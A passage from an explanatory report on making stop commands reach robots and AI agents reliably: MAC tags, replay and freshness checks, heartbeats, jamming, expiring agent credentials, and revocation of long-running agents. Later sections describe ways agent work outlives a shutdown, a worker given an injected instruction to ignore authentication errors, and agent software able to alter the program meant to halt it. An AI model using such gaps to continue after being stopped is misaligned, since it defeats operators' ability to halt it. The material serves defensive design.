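A robot that spent too long on cryptography would respond late to every command. Bonaci and colleagues tested this by placing an extra computer, with a 2.5-gigahertz processor, between the surgeon's console and the Raven II to do the cryptographic work. With keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, they saw no noticeable rise in processor use compared with only forwarding the packets. Memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes on average.

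People often find these figures more reassuring than they should, because the team measured AES encryption, not a MAC. Encryption alone hides a message but does not reliably reveal that someone has altered it. The team also left the robot's own computer out of the calculation. The experiment does show that a very ordinary processor can keep up with cryptography on a surgeon's command stream, and computing a MAC is similar work. However, the team expected that encrypting and authenticating the robot's video would slow the link unacceptably.

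Sonaglio and colleagues measured whether tags delay commands by running their simulated drone link for three five-minute periods with MAVLink signing and three without. Commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive in both cases. The drone and ground station were programs on a test network, without a real autopilot or radio, so the result is better evidence about the tag than about any particular aircraft.

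Signatures take more time and space than shared-key tags. Dieber and colleagues cite benchmarks in which creating a signature with RSA, an older scheme, took 6.05 milliseconds and checking it took 0.16. That is easily fast enough for a single stop command. But the Raven II's console sends about 1,000 packets a second, which leaves one millisecond for each, and all of them need protection because a forged movement command halted the robot. A shared-key tag suits such a stream much better. RSA signatures are also large, at 256 bytes each in the same estimate, compared with 64 for elliptic-curve signatures such as Ed25519.

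### The last stretch to the motors

Sabouri notes that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. A robot's main computer may check the tag on a stop command and then send the command, without a tag, over an internal wire to a motor controller. The *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a small self-driving car whose main computer sends steering and motor commands to a smaller controller, which passes the motor command to another. The packets on both links carry a checksum but no tag.

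A 25-byte command takes 2.2 milliseconds to cross the first link. At that speed, the 13 bytes MAVLink adds to sign a message would take about another 1.1 milliseconds, plus the time the small processor needs to compute the tag. That delay is noticeable on a slow wire but probably tolerable for a stop command.

Some motors cannot check a tag. *Exploring Hardware Vulnerabilities in Robotic Actuators* (2025) examines a popular family of servomotors that do not support encryption or authentication and whose messages end in a single checksum byte. The researchers placed a hidden module on the wire between the controller and a motor. It could change a command, or hold it back and return a normal status report. If it held back a stop command, the controller would receive confirmation while the motor kept turning.

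Because these motors cannot check who sent a command, the researchers looked for the intruder by timing the motors' replies. A module that relays messages delays the replies, even when it does nothing harmful. In tests of 4,000 instructions with the module and 4,000 without it, the method flagged every instruction that passed through the module, with few false alarms for movement commands and simple status queries. It works only if the motor normally replies at a steady pace. It raises an alarm for a person to investigate, whereas a tag would let the motor reject the altered command immediately.

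*Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme* (2026) proposes another way to protect older equipment. It puts authentication data into the lowest bits of each sensor reading, which somewhat reduces the quality of control. If the two ends lose synchronization, the control system is unaffected. The scheme protects the readings a controller receives, not the commands it sends, and its designers have not yet tried it on a real industrial testbed. None of these three works measures the overhead of a conventional tag between a robot's main computer and its motors.

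### What a valid tag proves

If the key has stayed secret and the checking software works as intended, a valid tag proves that a holder of the key made the message and that nobody has changed it since. With a MAC, that holder could be the receiver, because the receiver has the key too.

A device usually holds the key, so a valid tag does not show who was using that device. If a supervisor leaves a logged-in tablet on a bench, anyone who picks it up can send a stop command that passes every check. A tag alone also does not show whether a command is new or a replay of an earlier one.

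## Recognising a replayed or delayed stop

A replayed stop command passes the tag check because the same key and message always give the same MAC tag. Digital signatures have the same weakness, because the old signature still matches the old message.

To make old messages recognisable, the sender includes a freshness value in every message and computes the tag over that as well. The value can be a counter, a timestamp or a random number that the receiver has just chosen. An old message carries an old value, which nobody can change without making the tag invalid.

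A message can be old the first time it arrives, so detecting copies is not enough. *Attacks on the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Preuß Mattsson, Fornehed and colleagues, 2024), a draft for the internet's main standards body, calls freshness "completely different from replay protection". CoAP is a protocol for small networked devices such as sensors and door locks. In the draft's example, someone on the network path holds back a genuine request to unlock a door and releases it after the owner has given up and walked away. The lock has never received that request before and the tag is valid, so the door opens. A delayed stop command could likewise halt a robot after its operator has dealt with the problem and restarted it. An overloaded network can cause such a delay without any attacker.

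### Counters

With a counter, the sender numbers its messages and the receiver stores the highest number it has accepted. If that number is 57, the receiver accepts 58 or 63 but rejects 57 and 12. Because the receiver allows gaps, a lost packet doesn't cause later ones to be rejected. The Raven II already numbered its packets this way, but had no authentication tag to protect the numbers.

A strict counter discards any message that arrives after a higher-numbered one. If a stop command has number 58 and a routine command with number 59 arrives first, the robot ignores the stop. Many protocols therefore store which recent numbers have arrived and accept the missing ones late. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues give default ranges of 64 messages for DTLS and 32 for OSCORE, two security protocols used with CoAP. A range of 64 messages lasts 64 milliseconds on a link that carries 1,000 packets a second,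 but more than an hour on one that carries a command a minute. Reducing the range to zero prevents the robot from accepting a message after a newer one has arrived. It does not prevent the robot from accepting a delayed message if that was the last one the operator sent, because its number is still the highest.

Both ends need to keep their count through a restart. If the robot loses its count and starts again from zero, it will accept every message recorded under the current key. If the operator's device loses its count and starts again from one, the robot will reject its commands, including genuine stops, until the device's count passes the last number the robot accepted. Agreeing on a new key after each restart solves both problems, since old tags no longer match, but the two ends must exchange several messages before the robot can accept the first command.

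### Timestamps

With timestamps, the sender writes the time into each message and the receiver compares it with its own clock. The receiver rejects any message older than a set limit, known as the acceptance window. Unlike a counter, this check catches a message that is already too old when it first arrives.

The time window alone does not catch a message replayed within a few seconds, so the receiver also stores the identifiers of recent messages. It can delete each identifier once the message is old enough for the window to reject it. Losing one packet does not affect the next. A restart may erase the stored identifiers, but a robot that starts up stationary can wait one full window before accepting an order to move.

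The main weakness of checking timestamps is the receiver's clock. A small controller may have no battery-powered clock, so after a restart it lacks the correct time until it gets it from the network or GPS. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues note that a receiver accepts old requests if its clock moves backward and rejects genuine ones if it moves forward. An attacker may be able to move the clock either way with a fake time server or false radio time signals. For a stop command, a clock that runs ahead is more worrying, because the robot then rejects a genuine stop as too old.

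### How MAVLink 2 combines the two

The drone protocol MAVLink 2 uses the six-byte timestamp in its signed messages as both a clock and a counter. According to MAVLink, the timestamp counts 10-microsecond steps since the start of 2015, and six bytes are enough to keep counting until 2104. The sender must increase the timestamp by at least one for every message, even if the clock has not advanced.

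The receiver stores the latest timestamp for each stream (a combination of sending system, component and link ID). It discards a message that is older than the last one from the same stream, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own time. On a busy stream, the first test accounts for nearly all rejections. The one-minute limit matters when a stream is new or has been quiet.

As written, the first test rejects only older timestamps, so it would let through an immediate copy of the latest message. docs.rs' *mavlink-core 0.18.0*, a library for the protocol, prevents this by rejecting equal timestamps too.

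A correctly signed message with a later timestamp moves the receiver's time forward. An incorrectly signed one must never do so, even if the receiver is set to accept such messages. Otherwise an attacker could advance the receiver's time and make the operator's messages look old. A forged packet with a high sequence number had a similar effect on the Raven II.

MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute and, after a restart, using the later of the saved time and the system clock. The PX4 autopilot saves the time only when the owner installs a key and during an orderly shutdown, but according to PX4, most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time is then usually from the day the key was installed, perhaps months earlier. Until GPS or a newer signed message corrects the time, commands recorded since that day can look new.

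Correcting the time from GPS is not fully reliable either. *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol* (Colton, Oracevic and Dilek, 2025) describes attacking the signing scheme by manipulating GPS time, without having the drone's secret key. The attack was tested in simulation and on real hardware.

The rule can also block a legitimate operator. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that the link ID is meant to stop an attacker from recording a message on one channel, such as a request to disarm the drone, and replaying it on another. But if two ground stations control the same drone over different radios and use the same link ID, the drone treats them as one stream. It then rejects many correctly signed messages, possibly including a stop command, from whichever station has the older timestamps. Unless a developer raises the limit, the standard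 C library also tracks only 16 streams and rejects any new ones.

### Challenge and response

In a challenge-response protocol, the receiver chooses a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the operator's device. The device adds the nonce to the stop command and computes the tag over both. The receiver checks the tag and the nonce, then deletes the nonce so that nobody can use it again.

This method needs no shared clock, only a simple timer on the robot to measure how long the answer took. A restart is also harmless, because the robot loses only the nonce awaiting an answer and can issue another. The random nonces must not repeat, or an old answer would fit a new question.

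If the operator's device has to request a nonce before sending a stop command, stopping takes an extra round trip. The request, the nonce and the stop must each cross the network in turn, whereas an ordinary stop command crosses it once. On a link with a delay of 300 milliseconds each way, the stop takes effect after 900 milliseconds instead of 300. A vehicle moving at 2 metres a second travels another 1.2 metres in the extra 600 milliseconds.

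Packet loss makes the difference larger. If the link loses one packet in ten at random, a single stop command gets through 90 per cent of the time, while all three messages get through about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The operator's device can retry after a loss, but each attempt takes time.

A robot can avoid the wait by supplying nonces in advance, so the operator's device always has a current one. Boston Dynamics' Spot similarly exchanges challenges and responses continuously for its remote emergency stop. For devices where freshness matters, Preuß Mattsson and colleagues recommend CoAP's standard challenge-and-response option, unless the application already has its own challenge or timestamp mechanism.

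### Choosing how old a stop may be

Anyone who uses timestamps has to choose a maximum message age, and no limit is right in every case. Suppose an operator presses stop and the network delays the message for 20 seconds. If the operator pressed the button only once, the robot should still stop when the message arrives. But if the operator pressed it again, the second message got through, and the operator has since resumed the robot, it should ignore the delayed message.

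| Time | Operator presses once | Operator presses twice |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | First stop sent, then delayed | First stop sent, then delayed |
| 12:00:02 | Robot still moving | Second stop arrives; robot halts |
| 12:00:15 | Robot still moving | Operator resumes the robot |
| 12:00:20 | First stop arrives | First stop arrives |
| Result with a 10-second limit | Missed stop: robot keeps moving | Robot correctly keeps working |
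| Result with a 30-second limit | Robot halts late | False stop: robot halts again |

The delayed message is identical in both cases. It has a valid tag, the same timestamp and an identifier the robot has not seen, so no check on the message alone can distinguish the two cases. The robot's history does differ, because in the second case the operator resumed the robot after sending the first stop.

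MAVLink's ordering rule handles the second case well. If the same ground station sent the resume command on the same link, the old stop has an earlier timestamp than the resume command, and the drone discards it. But any later message from that station has the same effect, so in the first case a routine signed command that arrived at 12:00:19 would make the drone discard a stop that the operator still wanted.

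### RCAN's separate rules for stops

The Robot Communication and Autonomy Network protocol, or RCAN, is an open specification for sending commands to robots, and it treats stops differently from other messages. RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention*, introduced in version 1.5, sets these rules:

| Message | Maximum age | If the identifier is a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | 30 seconds by default | Reject |
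| Stop | 10 seconds | Obey and log a warning |
| Resume | 10 seconds | Reject |

An owner can set the limit for ordinary commands anywhere from 5 to 300 seconds, but the limit for safety messages cannot exceed 10 seconds. RCAN's *Message Format* classifies resume as a safety message, so the 10-second maximum applies to it too.

The exemption for repeated identifiers makes sense because a genuine stop may arrive twice. Under RCAN's *Quality of Service*, the sender repeats a stop if no acknowledgement arrives within half a second, and gives up after three retries. If the first copy halted the robot and only the acknowledgement was lost, a strict rule would reject the retry as a replay and leave the operator unsure whether the robot had stopped. With the exemption, someone who has recorded a stop can use it to halt the robot again, but the recording works for only 10 seconds, and few operators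 will have cleared an emergency stop by then.

The age limits are harder to defend. Under RCAN's default settings, a robot would obey a 20-second-old order to drive forward but reject a 20-second-old order to stop. The specification's reason is that a badly delayed stop could cause confusion, as in the second case in the timeline. But an old order to move can cause at least as much confusion, and it also sets the machine in motion.

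Clock errors can also shorten or lengthen the 10-second window considerably. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* allows a robot's clock to be up to 5 seconds wrong. A stop therefore expires after 5 real seconds if the clock runs 5 seconds ahead, or after 15 if it runs 5 seconds behind. If the clock on the operator's device is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, the range becomes 0 to 20 seconds, and at the low end the robot would reject a stop that had hardly been delayed.

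The same document requires a robot to always accept a stop, even when its clock is not synchronised. This protects against the fault just described but is hard to reconcile with the rule that the robot must reject any stop older than 10 seconds, because a robot with an unreliable clock cannot determine how old a message is.

RCAN's documents also conflict on how to handle repeated stops. Under the replay rules, the robot obeys a repeated stop. Under the delivery rules, it acknowledges the stop again without processing it, on the assumption that it is already halted. The general message rules require robots to reject every repeated identifier within a session, with no stated exemption for stops. If an operator has resumed the robot in the meantime, a repeated stop halts it again under the replay rules but leaves it moving under the other two.

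These problems matter less than they would in an established standard. RCAN's maintainer labels its current version, 3.2.2, stable. RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026) says that Craig Merry designed and maintains the protocol and hopes to hand it over to an independent Robot Registry Foundation. Robot Registry Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes Merry as a software engineer and robotics hobbyist. The foundation does not yet exist as a legal entity, according to RCAN's *Robot Registry Foundation Governance Proposal*.

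RCAN shows little sign of adoption. Its *Implementations* page, which dates from version 1.2, lists five: two official programming libraries, Merry's own OpenCastor robot software, a Raspberry Pi robot that runs OpenCastor, and one other community project. None is from a commercial robot maker. The official Python library still includes the replay check. OpenCastor's *Blog* describes a May 2026 demonstration in which a low-cost robot arm carried out signed commands and refused altered ones. RCAN is therefore useful as a worked example of separate rules for stops, but not as evidence that the robot industry uses them.

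### Why resuming needs a stricter rule

Suppose a command arrives and the robot cannot be sure that it is genuine and current. Let p be the probability that it is. If the command is a stop, let M be the harm from ignoring a genuine one and F the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

For a crane with brakes that hold its load, a missed stop might be 1,000 times as harmful as a false one. The crane should then obey any stop with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being genuine. For a resume command the ratio is reversed, because ignoring a genuine one delays the operator by a few seconds, while obeying a false one may start the crane with someone underneath. The crane should then resume only if the command is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be genuine.

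Repetition also matters less for stop commands than for resume commands, because a second stop has no effect on a robot that is already halted, whereas a single replayed resume command can undo a genuine stop. In field tests by Andersson and colleagues, an unwanted start command undid genuine stops on cranes.

RCAN keeps a robot stopped until an operator clears the stop with an authenticated command. Together with the rule against repeated resume commands, this should prevent an attacker who has only recorded old messages from restarting the robot.

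### When halting is dangerous

The argument for accepting doubtful stops depends on a false stop doing little harm. If a drone switches off its motors in the air, F may be as large as M, which raises the threshold from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, and it may be higher still if the drone is over a crowd. The same problem arises with a surgical robot halfway through a delicate step or a walking robot on a staircase. On these machines, obeying repeated stops lets an attacker with a recording cause harm.

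The harm a false stop can do depends on how the machine stops. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* describes the safe stop after a lost connection as slowing to zero speed and holding. A drone that did this would hover, so a false stop would be little more than a nuisance. But the safety conformance document describes a stop after a software failure as setting all motor outputs to a "safe/zero state". The two stops are much the same for a wheeled robot, but a drone with zero motor output falls.

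It is therefore better to base the freshness rule on a command's effect than on its name. A drone can reasonably accept a doubtful order to hover, because hovering for a minute does little harm. An order to cut the motors in flight needs at least as strict a check as an order to start them.

### Old stops and AI agents

Freshness checks should work at least as well for an AI agent on a company's servers as for a robot, because the servers normally have accurate clocks and permanent storage. Challenge and response also suits an agent better than a moving crane, because an extra round trip of a fifth of a second matters much less to an agent whose tool calls may run for minutes.

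Unlike a single robot, a hosted service may receive a stop command on any of several servers. If each server keeps its own list of identifiers, a message that one has already accepted will look new to another. MAVLink's C library has the same problem with several radio channels, and its documentation tells developers to share one record of timestamps across all of them.

A stop command that names a session does nothing if it is replayed after that session has ended. But if a user interrupts an agent and gives it new instructions in the same session, an old stop could interrupt the new work. Naming the task as well as the session would prevent this.

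The harm from a false stop depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that is summarising documents can start again with little loss. But if an agent has deleted customer records from an old database and not yet written them to the new one, stopping it may leave the company worse off than letting it finish.

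## Jamming, lost messages and heartbeats

Tags and freshness values only help with messages that arrive. An attacker who blocks the link can keep a stop command from arriving without creating or altering any message, so more cryptography cannot get the command through.

Attackers usually block a radio link by jamming it, which means drowning the signal in interference. Sabouri cites a survey in which constant jamming of a Wi-Fi link pushed packet errors to effectively 100 per cent once the legitimate signal was less than about two and a half times as strong as the interference. Small drones often share frequencies with Wi-Fi, and according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), even a moderately powerful jammer can cut them off completely. Transmitting at higher power helps for a while but drains the drone's battery. A second link or a relay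 gives commands another way through. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) describes a defence that detects interference and switches to another network path, and evaluates it by how closely a physical robot keeps to its route.

These measures make blocking harder, but none of them guarantees delivery.

### Running only while permission keeps arriving

Robot engineers deal with this by letting the machine run only while it keeps receiving permission. The operator's device sends a heartbeat at short intervals, and the machine halts if none arrives within a set time, called the timeout. Similarly, a dead man's handle on a train applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

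If someone now blocks the whole link, both the operator's stop command and the heartbeats are lost, so the machine halts when the timeout runs out, slightly later than if the command had arrived.

This works only if pressing stop also withdraws the permission. If the operator's device sends the stop as a separate message and continues sending normal heartbeats, an intermediary can keep the machine running by dropping the stop and passing on the heartbeats. A better design includes the operator's current command, run or stop, in every heartbeat. Each heartbeat also needs a tag and a freshness value, because an old or forged one could keep the machine moving after the operator has tried to stop it. The machine should therefore check heartbeats as strictly as resume commands.

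The same principle can apply to ordinary movement commands. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages developers to send Spot short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the app controlling it fails.

### Spot's E-Stop service

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a heartbeat system in three steps:

1. **Configuration.** An app tells the robot how many endpoints (programs that must give permission) to expect, and how long each may go without checking in.
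2. **Registration.** Each endpoint claims its place in that configuration.
3. **Check-in.** Each endpoint repeatedly sends the robot a stop level and an answer to the robot's latest challenge.

Each endpoint chooses one of three stop levels. CUT removes motor power immediately. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before it loses power. NONE allows the motors to have power but does not switch them on. The robot permits motor power only if every endpoint in the configuration has registered, has checked in within its timeout and has chosen NONE. If endpoints disagree, the most restrictive level applies, so any endpoint can halt the robot without the others being able to overrule it.

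The challenge is a 64-bit number, and the correct response is its bitwise complement, the same number with every bit flipped. In an 8-bit example, the response to 10110010 would be 01001101. A frozen program that kept repeating its last message would soon fail this test, because the robot issues a new challenge after each check-in and a wrong answer does not reset the timeout. An endpoint's first check-in always produces an error because it has no challenge to answer yet, and developers can safely ignore this error.

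Flipping bits requires no secret, so anyone who can read the challenge can work out the response. A correct answer shows that a live program is receiving the robot's messages, but it does not by itself prove whose program it is. Spot depends on its encrypted connection and user login for that.

A running program also doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. The client library documented in Boston Dynamics' *Estop* includes a component that checks in automatically at intervals, so a laptop left open can keep sending the check-ins that allow the robot to operate while the operator is at lunch.

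The protection depends heavily on the timeout. The service's protocol file (Boston Dynamics, 2022) describes two stages. When the first timeout expires, the robot tries to sit down before cutting power, and when the second expires, it cuts power whatever position it is in. By default the second comes about three to four seconds after the first, so if the first is set to five seconds, this forced cut would come roughly eight or nine seconds after the last valid check-in.

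Owners don't have to choose a five-second timeout. Spot's firmware itself verifies the check-ins of one special endpoint, but even that endpoint can have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours. A heartbeat with that timeout would be almost useless as a stop. Since version 3.3 of the software, owners can also operate the robot without the E-Stop service.

Boston Dynamics' documents differ on what happens if an app tries to change the configuration while the motors are on. According to the 2022 protocol file, the robot refuses the change, but *Robot Services* warns that the change will abruptly turn the motors off, which would make a standing robot drop. Developers should power the motors down before changing the configuration.

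### An open-source protective stop

The Open Source Safety Consortium, a group that publishes safety evidence alongside its designs, has built a simpler device on the same principle. *Protective Stop* (OSHWA, 2026), the device's entry in the Open Source Hardware Association's register, describes a low-cost remote with a physical stop switch. Two independent channels, one on each core of the remote's processor, read the switch in lockstep. The remote sends 10 heartbeats a second through an encrypted tunnel to a program on the machine. The program brings the machine to a controlled stop if the heartbeats carry a STOP message or stop arriving.

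The designers want every failure to result in "no message", which halts the machine. A dead battery pack, a broken cable or a crashed remote would all have this effect. This approach works best for failures on the remote's side. If the program on the machine froze, heartbeats might keep arriving, but the program could not detect when they stopped, so something outside it must also be able to halt the machine.

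The tunnel must also authenticate what it carries, as most modern tunnels do.

The association registered the design on 27 August 2026, but it certifies that hardware is open, not that it is safe. According to *Open Source Safety Consortium*, a post by one of the group's founders, the device is a prototype with a draft safety case and needs careful testing before production use. The group is aiming for the rigour of safety integrity level 3, the second-highest level. Polymath Robotics, a founding member, already uses the device.

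A protective stop is also more limited than an emergency stop. Polymath Robotics' *Polymath Protective Stop* describes it as a preventive, controlled shutdown for when there is no immediate danger, and warns against relying on it when someone's safety is under immediate threat.

### How many missed heartbeats to allow

A machine needs to tolerate some missing heartbeats, because it would hardly move on an ordinary wireless network if it halted at the first one, but tolerating a minute of silence would be dangerous. Calculation can partly determine how long it should wait before halting.

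As an illustration, suppose a remote sends 10 heartbeats a second and the link loses 5 per cent of them, each independently of the others. The machine halts after n losses in a row. If p is the chance of losing one heartbeat, the average number of heartbeats before this happens by bad luck is

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ).

For n = 3 this comes to about 8,420 heartbeats, or 14 minutes.

| Misses before halting | Approximate silence allowed | Average time between false stops |
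|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 0.4 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | 3.9 days |

Each extra missed heartbeat allowed before a stop makes false stops about 20 times rarer and adds a tenth of a second to the delay. Going from three misses to five seems worthwhile for most machines. A vehicle moving at 2 metres a second would travel another 40 centimetres before reacting, which is acceptable in an empty yard but perhaps not beside a person.

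How often a machine halts depends heavily on the quality of the link. If the loss rate doubles to 10 per cent, a machine that halts after five missed heartbeats does so about every three hours instead of every 3.9 days.

Real losses also tend to come in bursts, which makes the formula far too optimistic. Kraus (2026), in *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines*, lists the problems a factory robot faces on Wi-Fi, including switches between access points as it moves and delays well above 100 milliseconds. If each switch interrupted the link for 0.6 seconds, the robot would halt at every switch under all three settings in the table. Engineers therefore need to measure how long a link's interruptions last, as well as how many packets it loses.

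Kraus, who manages safety products for the industrial networking company HMS Networks, recommends treating the wireless network as a "black channel", which means assuming it is unreliable and relying on the safety protocol at each end to detect lost or damaged messages. A poor network then reduces availability, because the machines stop more often or need longer timeouts, but it should not cause them to miss a stop. Like the factory protocols discussed earlier, this approach protects against accidental errors but not deliberate forgery.

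### Stopping a machine by jamming it

If a system stops whenever heartbeats fail to arrive, a jammer can cause a false stop by blocking them. The attacker doesn't have to forge a message, so they need no key, recording or knowledge of the protocol.

For a crane whose brakes hold the load, it is worth accepting false stops to avoid missed ones. But the heartbeat weakens the protection that authentication provides against strangers halting the crane, because a stranger with a jammer can still do so by blocking the heartbeat messages.

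A longer timeout prevents brief interference from triggering a halt, and a second link makes a complete loss of contact less likely, but neither helps for long against someone who can block both links. The remaining defence is to make the halt as harmless as possible.

### Safe states when halting is dangerous

A machine's safe state is what it does when its heartbeats stop. A wheeled robot can usually brake to a standstill, but other machines may need several more seconds of controlled movement.

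Spot sits down first for this reason. Sabouri cites research on four-legged robots in which a system predicted falls with 95 per cent accuracy, an average of 395 milliseconds ahead. In the same research, robots hit the ground about three times as fast in uncontrolled falls as in controlled descents. A robot can use the warning to lower itself only if its motors still have power. As with a forged stop, the danger is greatest in mid-stride and on stairs.

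Drones have more options. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes settings that let the owner choose how long a drone waits after losing its ground station and whether it then holds its position, returns to its starting point, lands, disarms its motors, terminates the flight or does nothing. The right choice depends on where the drone is flying, since landing makes much more sense over a field than over a lake. Returning home helps only if the battery and the route allow it. Jamming that cuts the drone's link may also disrupt its navigation signals, so a plan that relies on GPS can fail at the same time.

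Polymath's software has a setting that turns off the requirement for a remote heartbeat, for use when a test driver or other worker on site has a physical emergency stop. The company marks it "use with extreme caution". With this setting, the machine keeps running if the remote stops sending heartbeats, so the person on site must be watching.

Mobile factory robots usually combine a local stop with a remote one. According to Kraus, they carry their own laser scanners, stop buttons and safety logic, which react very quickly to people close by. The slower wireless stop handles dangers the robot cannot detect, such as an emergency elsewhere in the building. A longer timeout on the wireless link is easier to accept because people standing in front of the robot don't depend on it.

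### Credentials that expire without a heartbeat

An AI agent has no motor power to cut, but it needs credentials to do most things that matter outside its own computer. Credentials are the keys and tokens it presents to a database, an email service or a code repository. If they expire unless someone keeps renewing them, an agent that loses contact with its operator also loses access to those services. Some proposals would apply the same principle to hardware by building expiring licences into AI chips.

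Ordinary tokens already expire, but slowly. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that delegates repairs of a company's software to 50 sub-agents. The assistant starts introducing security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. But the sub-agents' tokens are valid for an hour, so they can keep changing and deploying code until the tokens expire.

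Under Deochake's scheme, the parent agent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each sub-agent attaches the latest one to its requests. The service receiving a request rejects it if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. Because the parent issues heartbeats only at intervals and the service counts their age in whole intervals, a request can still succeed up to 40 seconds after the parent halts. The service needs only the parent's public key and a reasonably accurate clock. The sub-agents do not have to receive a stop message or cooperate.

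Deochake tested this with five worker agents running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After the parent was killed, workers with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. Workers whose credentials depended on heartbeats made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds, then none. Those 48 calls are still enough to delete many files. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It kept trying, but the service refused all ten attempts.

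The same trade-off between false stops and delay applies here, over a longer timescale. In a simulation with 10 per cent packet loss, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests. Deochake attributes this to the loss of four heartbeats in a row, but the refusal rate is about 15 times the chance of that happening (0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent). Agents that had not yet received their first heartbeat would account for most of the difference. A complete outage is more serious, because after 40 seconds it freezes every legitimate agent that depends on the parent. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work and suggests a grace period, which also gives unwanted agents longer to act.

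The heartbeat comes from the parent agent, whereas Spot's permission comes from the operator's side. If the operator's stop command never reaches the parent, the parent keeps signing heartbeats and its sub-agents keep working. The scheme therefore stops the sub-agents once someone has stopped the parent, but stopping the parent is a separate task unless its own credentials depend on a heartbeat from the operator. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can also keep producing heartbeats until the services receive an instruction over the network to reject that key.

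Short-lived tokens tied to a user's session are unsuitable for long tasks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that spends days or weeks arranging equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. Such an agent needs a lasting identity of its own, which someone must remove from every connected system if it is compromised. Deochake's scheme is a middle option, in which a token nominally lasts about a day but works only with a recent heartbeat. But a person cannot press a button every 10 seconds for three weeks, so a server would have to send the heartbeats. They would then show that the server was running, not that anyone was supervising the agent.

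Some products called kill switches do not use a heartbeat. The identity company Okta offers one for AI agents that an administrator must operate by hand. The administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the associated authorisation server, which prevents the agent from obtaining new tokens. Neither suspicious behaviour nor silence from the operator triggers it automatically.

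### Work that continues elsewhere

When a robot's motors lose power, the motion they were driving ends, but an agent's work can be spread over many computers, and some of it may be able to continue without the agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's task can continue after a shutdown that appears successful. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker on another computer can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

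| What the operator observes | What it establishes | What may still continue |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted it | Sub-tasks, queued messages and prepared actions |
| The agent's process exits | That one process has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other credentials |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it and work already accepted |

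An expired heartbeat would have the same limits. It blocks new requests to services that check it, but it cannot recall a request that a service has already accepted. It also has no effect on a program that needs no credentials, such as one deleting files on the agent's own computer.

Even local stops can be unreliable. In all five test runs reported in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the command for stopping a background task in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, an action can still take effect after the software reports a cancellation or timeout.

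Sub-agents can likewise keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt everything it has started. This requires a record of what the parent started, which is easier to keep within one company than across several. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that a combination of broader interventions may be necessary for an agent that has escaped its intended environment without its operator's knowledge.

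Zhu and Wang propose making the final check where the action would take effect. The operator retires the original permission, and each provider then installs a barrier that blocks further actions relying on it. Providers also account for messages in transit, since two queues can both look empty while a message is moving from one to the other. Work supported by another permission that is still valid can continue. In their small test suite, an already scheduled task still took effect when the operator only cancelled it or only retired the permission, but not when a barrier was also in place.

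Their system reports one of three results: the permission can no longer cause anything, it still can, or nobody can tell. It reports the third whenever a provider cannot supply the necessary evidence. A robot can safely treat silence as an order to halt, but an operator who hears nothing from a provider cannot assume that the agent has stopped working there.

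## When the AI runs on the computer that handles the command

Tags, freshness values and heartbeats protect a stop command until the receiving computer has checked it. They rely on that computer to check the command correctly and carry it out. If an AI agent's software runs on the same computer, it may be able to change the program that should halt it.

### Where the guarantee ends

Suppose one computer runs both the command handler and the agent, and an operator sends it an authenticated command to stop session 41. The handler verifies the tag and the timestamp, then records that session 41 should stop. The harness reads this record before starting the next round of the agent's loop.

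Cryptography covers only the first half of this sequence. Once the handler has accepted the message, the order is an untagged value in memory or on disk, and any program with sufficient privileges, the permissions granted by the operating system, can change it. A program's privileges depend mainly on the user account it runs under, which determines the files it may change and the other programs it may shut down. Two programs under the same account can usually shut each other down and change each other's files. A program under an administrator account can override nearly all such limits.

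None of this breaks the MAC. The tag on the operator's order is still correct, but it doesn't show what the computer did after checking it.

Rescorla and Korver note that protocol designers can still limit the damage from a compromised computer. Digital signatures or a separate key for each machine keep malicious software on one computer from producing valid stop commands for the others. However, no choice of key ensures that a genuine stop takes effect on the compromised computer itself.

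### Malicious software on the Raven II's control computer

Bonaci and colleagues assumed that staff would keep intruders away from the surgical robot's computer. A year later, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues tested what could happen if an intruder got in, in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016). They considered such a break-in quite likely because attackers had already entered hospital networks through other equipment, in one case a blood gas analyser.

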